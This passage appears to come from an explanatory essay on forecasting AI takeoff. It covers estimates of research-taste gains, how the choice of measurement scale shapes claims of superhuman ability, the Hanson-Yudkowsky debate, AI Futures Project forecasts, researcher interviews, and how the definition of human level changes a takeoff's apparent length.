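| 2.5 | A company where everyone equals the best researcher with a real company |

Forecasters have disagreed about which figure to use. Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion represents an increase in researchers' ability as an increase in their number. For example, if making everyone one standard deviation more able speeds up research as much as tripling the staff, the model triples the staff. Davidson had implicitly assumed that ten times as much effective training compute would make researchers progress 4 times as fast. When he checked this against the survey, using Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute it takes to get from a weaker expert to a better one, he at first got only 1.5 times.

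Davidson had used the 2.5. A reader pointed out that a company staffed by copies of one model has no mix of abilities, so a better model improves every researcher at once, and the right figure is 6.25. Davidson agreed, and his result rose to 2.2. A short calculation reproduces the size of the change. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain, a gap of 3 standard deviations takes 2.5 tenfold gains to cross. If the whole gap is a factor of 6.25, each tenfold gain is a factor of 6.25^(1/2.5), or about 2.1, compared with 1.4 if the whole gap is a factor of 2.5.

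The reader was right about copies, but 6.25 also includes differences in engineering skill. If AI already does the engineering as well as anyone, a better model mainly improves the choice of experiments. The figure for that is 3.25, which makes each tenfold gain worth a factor of only 1.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland also used 3.25 for AI above the best human. They multiplied it by itself and concluded that a superintelligent AI researcher would make research about ten times as fast as a superhuman one would. Using 6.25 would have given 39 times. The results per tenfold gain are all lower than Davidson's 4, though some of the difference arises because Greenblatt's rate assumes that the company spends part of each gain on speed and extra copies.

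Eight acquaintances' answers about a hypothetical company aren't enough to establish which multiple is right. Their answers may reflect who gets credit for successful projects as much as who has the best taste. In a real company, the best researchers also choose directions for everyone else, so judging by the median researcher there may overestimate how well a company of only median researchers would do.

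### Whether the pattern continues above the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland think research taste could go far beyond the best human's. They see no sign that it levels off near the top, where the best researchers still seem to be far ahead of the very good ones. They argue that it would be a coincidence if the best researcher alive were also close to the best possible, and compare this reasoning to guessing how long a thing will last from how long it has lasted already. They speculate that a thousand or a million Earths might produce somebody with ten times the taste, and that AI could go much further, since its designers can change the size of the "brain" and the way it learns. They guess that the best possible taste is at least a thousand times as good as the best human's.

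Davidson considers a reason why returns might increase. Every human researcher works in a field where people of similar ability have already taken the easy ideas. The first system to exceed them all would find ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before it. He suggests testing this by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best. If the best gains an unusually large advantage from having no equal, the gap between those two should be surprisingly wide. But in a survey with twelve responses, the gain in taste for each standard deviation was about the same near the top as over the whole upper half. This supports the model's formula within the human range, but not a steeper one.

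Greenblatt is less sure about what happens further up. He agrees that the best AI researchers are far better than typical ones, so returns probably don't vanish immediately. But 6 standard deviations above the best human is a bigger gap than the one between the median and the best, and returns could fall sharply just past the human range even if they show no sign of falling within it.

Suppose that 5% of the experiments a median researcher chooses lead to an improvement. The best researcher, at 3.7 times the median's value, would succeed 18.5% of the time. The superintelligent researcher, at 50.7 times, would have to succeed more than 250% of the time, which is impossible. Even a system that never chose a bad experiment would be only 20 times as good as the median. To do better, it would have to learn more from each result or find bigger improvements, which would be hard if most of those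 remaining are small.

### Whether people and AI vary in the same way

AI may also not improve in the same ways that an exceptional person differs from an average one. Grace suggested that people differ partly because some carry more harmful mutations than others. If so, part of each standard deviation reflects the harm those mutations do. More computing and better algorithms do not repair that kind of harm, but they may improve other things, such as how many facts a system knows or how many steps it can follow without a mistake.

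A high exam score is also weaker evidence of an AI's other abilities than of a person's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which six models did tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Such a model might score several standard deviations above the median professional on an exam even though an employer would still prefer the professional.

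Greenblatt expects AI to be far beyond humans at some parts of a job by the time it equals top experts at the whole job. A single number for its overall ability would then combine very different levels of skill. Two systems might both be "6 standard deviations above the best", one because it has remarkable ideas and the other because it tests ordinary ideas with superhuman care.

It is also unclear how anyone would measure research taste above the human level. Anthropic's TASTE test scores a model by how often it agrees with experienced AI safety researchers about which research proposals are better. This is sensible while the model is worse than the researchers, but a better model will sometimes lose points for disagreeing with them when they are wrong. *TastyBench* avoids asking experts by ranking papers by how quickly other papers cite them. But citations also depend on fashion and famous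 authors, and a paper nobody understands may attract very few. It would be more informative to let models and people choose experiments, run them all and compare the improvements, although this would take a lot of computing.

### Progress that is linear or exponential

Even with perfect tests, "twice the gap" may have no definite meaning, because the size of a gap depends on the scale used. Ord separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. The first is that people disagree about what to measure. Some mean a system's abilities, and others, such as Chollet, mean how efficiently it acquires new ones. The second is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them.

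Chess shows the second difficulty. An Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, increasing tenfold every eight years. Ord notes that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with exponential progress elsewhere, although the difference may be due only to the choice of scale.

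The scale also decides how far a program is above the best human. With the ratings given earlier for a beginner, the best human and the best program in 2020:

| Player | Elo rating | Strength, if the beginner's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 1 |
| Best human | 2882 | About 160,000 |
| Best program | 3558 | About 7.8 million |

The program's lead over the best human is about a third of the best human's lead over the beginner when measured by rating, but 48 times that lead when measured by strength. If superintelligence at chess required a lead twice as large as the best human's lead over the beginner, the program would fall far short by rating and qualify easily by strength.

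The AI Futures Project's definition avoids this problem because it uses only the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms, which is the same whether chess is measured by rating or by strength. But the method needs people to compare the AI with. On a normal curve, about one researcher in nine billion billion would be at least 9 standard deviations above the median, and Greenblatt estimates that human variation ends at or before that point. An AI that outperforms every possible human is in the 100th percentile, and so is another AI that is far better still. To distinguish them, a forecaster has to assume how the curve continues beyond humans, which again requires choosing a scale.

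Some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. Ord points out that if a system's ability became infinite at some date, its logarithm would become infinite on the same date. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale, so a graph that curves upwards does not by itself show an intelligence explosion.

A measure can even become infinite when nothing extraordinary has happened. A system that fails at one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks between failures. If it never fails, that number is infinite, although its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord observes that time horizons behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be worse than a person at learning on the job or having original ideas. He has a similar doubt about effective compute. With current methods,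 even an unlimited amount might not make AI better than people at work where nobody has a clear way to score the results.

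## How long the step from human level to superintelligence is expected to take

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when human-level AI arrives. Two forecasters might both expect superintelligence in 2040, while one expects human-level AI in 2028 and the other in 2039. The first expects people to have twelve years with roughly human-level machines before superintelligence arrives, and the second expects only one. A forecast of this interval also has to specify when it starts and ends, and forecasters have made very different choices.

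### Early forecasts

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI would at some point become far more intelligent than anything else around, in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He counted from a level well below the best humans to the point where the AI could produce, in a short time, technology that people would need decades to develop. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario of that period as a small team's "unimpressive" system that reaches superintelligence in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. AI would then cross the whole range of human ability within that time. Yudkowsky has since conceded that crossing that range alone took AI years.

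Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought a mind's ability comes mostly from a lot of knowledge and many small improvements, and much less from a few deep insights about its design. Because no single team could produce all of that, he expected AI projects to trade tools and ideas, as companies do, and advance more or less together.

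Hanson still thought that the world as a whole could change quickly. The world economy took about 900 years to double in the farming era and about 15 years in the industrial era. He thought that another jump of that size was possible, most likely through computer simulations of human brains, and that the economy might then double every few months or even weeks. If it doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

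In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people, mostly researchers in AI or its theory, to take a survey, and 170 replied. Respondents estimated how long it would take to get from machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance that this would take no more than two years and a 75% chance that it would take no more than thirty. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, the medians were 5% and 50%.

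Most of these respondents thought a jump from human level to superintelligence within two years was unlikely. The survey asked only about periods of two years and 30 years, so someone who expected superintelligence after five years and someone who expected it after 25 could have given the same answers.

### The AI Futures forecasts

Much shorter intervals appeared in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI surpasses the best programmers, then the best AI researchers, and then everyone at everything, all within months in 2027. The AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind the scenario in December 2025 with its new model. The clock in the new forecast starts when AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company, and stops at superintelligence. Lifland published both the model's results with his own parameters and the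 forecast he made after adjusting them:

| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland's adjustment mostly raises the chance of a takeoff of one to three years. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Lifland thinks these take longer to speed up than software research, but could make a substantial difference after a year or so. They would matter most if software improvements alone were not enough to reach superintelligence. He also expects companies with a vast supply of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model are more likely to make its predicted takeoff too fast than too slow, but he gave this less weight.

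The forecast is wide partly because the model's simulations differ in whether better research taste alone can keep research accelerating. In 38% of simulations it can, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes less time than the last. These include the 17% of simulations in which the acceleration is at least as strong as *AI 2027* assumed. In the other 62%, taste alone is not enough, and reaching superintelligence depends more on adding chips.

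Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, although he trusts the model less about takeoff than about when AI will automate coding. In the model, takeoffs that start early tend to be fast, because the same assumptions about how easily AI improves make takeoff both earlier and faster. But Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated enormous computing power by then.

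On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland gave a median of two years for the interval, with a 20% chance of more than about ten (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). His median for the shorter step from automated coding to AI that equals top experts at virtually everything was 1.25 years.

These figures can be consistent with the dates he gave in the same conversation, 2032 for automated coding and 2036 for superintelligence, even though those dates are four years apart. When long delays are possible, the median of a total can exceed the sum of the medians of its parts. Suppose that automated coding is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and that the step to superintelligence is equally likely to take one, two or eight years. The middle date for superintelligence among the nine combinations is 2036, four years after the middle date for coding, although the middle interval is only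 two years. Subtracting one published median from another can therefore greatly overestimate how long a forecaster expects the takeoff to last.

Lifland also connects the length of takeoff with the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. A company two months ahead of its rivals has only a slightly better model if takeoff lasts ten years, but could have a much more capable one if takeoff is very fast. It could then get so much more value from each chip that it might buy chips from its competitors, increasing its lead.

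### What moved the forecasts in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland's median for automated coding went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main evidence was that time horizons on programming tasks were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half as they had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. Their medians for AI that equals top experts at virtually everything also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

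The next update, in August, did affect the interval. Until then, the AI Futures Project had let software improvements take effect without a new training run. The revised model simulates the training a company needs before it can use an improvement, a delay that Ord calls generation time. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the other direction, early results on research taste led Lifland to raise by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. On the overall effect, the project says only that the new treatment of training makes takeoff "somewhat slower".

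Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time in August. He adjusted both ends of the range for the step from automated coding to top-expert level. Because the model leaves out faster chip production, he capped the step at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances in each simulation. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, since real research may contain unavoidable delays that the model omits. These numbers are guesses, but they show that very short and very long takeoffs depend on different omissions. An unforeseen delay of a few months could rule out a three-month takeoff but would hardly affect an eight-year one.

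The authors also clarified that they forecast how fast AI would progress if only technical limits held it back. Governments could lengthen the interval. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an interview about the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo describes an agreement in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s and allow superintelligence only in 2040. The pause would give researchers time to work out how to make superintelligent systems share human values, which he does not think they could do in a few months. The proposal's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

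The same interview summary uses "takeoff" to mean the point at which AI research is fully automated, and gives the end of 2028 as Kokotajlo's median estimate for it. The estimate does not cover how long the step to superintelligence would take after that.

### Interviews with AI researchers

The AI Futures forecasts come from a few people who work closely together. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a wider group for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they spoke with 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

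The interviewers asked participants how AI would speed up AI research, whether this would feed back on itself, and whether they expected an intelligence explosion. They also asked what milestones would signal a rapid acceleration, how *AI 2027* compared with participants' own expectations, and what risks they saw. The interviewers did not ask how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, so the interviews are useful for the participants' reasoning rather than for a typical estimate of that time.

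Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then works more independently, and finally makes discoveries. Their predictions diverged on what happens after AI develops AI by itself. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and running experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

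Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. One former company researcher explained that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections prove false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Academics said that their own culture rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot.

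People's employers did not fully determine their views. One researcher at a leading company expected a threshold after which models could judge their own answers and progress would no longer have to wait for humans. Another at a leading company thought the change was already happening gradually. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

The group is too small and too selective to show what share of AI researchers hold each view. Only 14% of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them through earlier participants' recommendations. The interviews also predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so a participant who doubted in 2025 that AI could contribute much to research may have changed their mind since.

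### When the effects reach the rest of society

All these forecasts estimate the time until AI reaches some level of ability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus more on when society changes. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress does. They reject the view that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

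The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an example of why adoption can be slow. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. The essay argues that many fields use methods decades behind the newest ones, partly because of such risks.

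Kokotajlo partly agrees. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he says that even if AI systems think 100 times as fast as people, social change also has to wait for humans, who think at the usual speed. He expects the pace to be somewhere in between, because AI assistants would help people keep up.

Slow adoption is a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to accept it. But if that research needs many more chips and power stations, the company depends on construction, permits and suppliers, and the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe could delay superintelligence as well as its effects.

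### One timeline, several takeoffs

The choice of starting point can make the same events look like a fast or a slow takeoff. Suppose, with invented dates, that superintelligence arrives in year 10 and that AI passes these levels on the way:

| Year | What AI can do | Time left until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Matches the average adult at most cognitive tasks | 10 years |
| 7 | Does all the coding at a leading AI company | 3 years |
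| 8 | Matches the best human AI researcher | 2 years |
| 9½ | Matches the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | 6 months |

People who agree on every event could still disagree about how long the takeoff lasted, and so about who predicted it correctly, if they define human level differently. Someone who measures from when AI matches the average adult would report a slow takeoff of ten years. Someone who measures from when it matches the best researcher would report two years, and someone who waits until it equals the best humans at everything would report a fast takeoff of six months.

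The ten-year figure mostly measures how fast people improved AI, because they still did much of the research for the first seven or eight years. It is therefore poor evidence against the claim that AI improves quickly once it can do the research itself. But the six-month figure does not support the popular claim that a machine slightly above the average human would soon make itself superintelligent, because in this timeline such a machine existed for most of a decade before superintelligence did.

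AI may also reach the levels in a different order. Suppose that it matches the best researcher in year 8, two years before superintelligence, but remains worse than the average adult at learning on the job until three months before superintelligence. Takeoff then lasts two years if human level means matching the best researcher, but only three months if it means matching the average adult in every ability, even though the average adult sounds like the lower standard.

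Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one, so it does not require a definition of human level. Suppose AI matches the average adult in year 0, and the economy grows by 3% a year until year 10 and then doubles in a year. Christiano would call this takeoff fast, despite the ten years that passed after AI matched the average adult. If companies instead adopted AI early enough for growth to reach 20% a year from year 5, the economy would double by year 9, and he would call the takeoff slow, even though AI went from the level of the best humans to superintelligence in six months.
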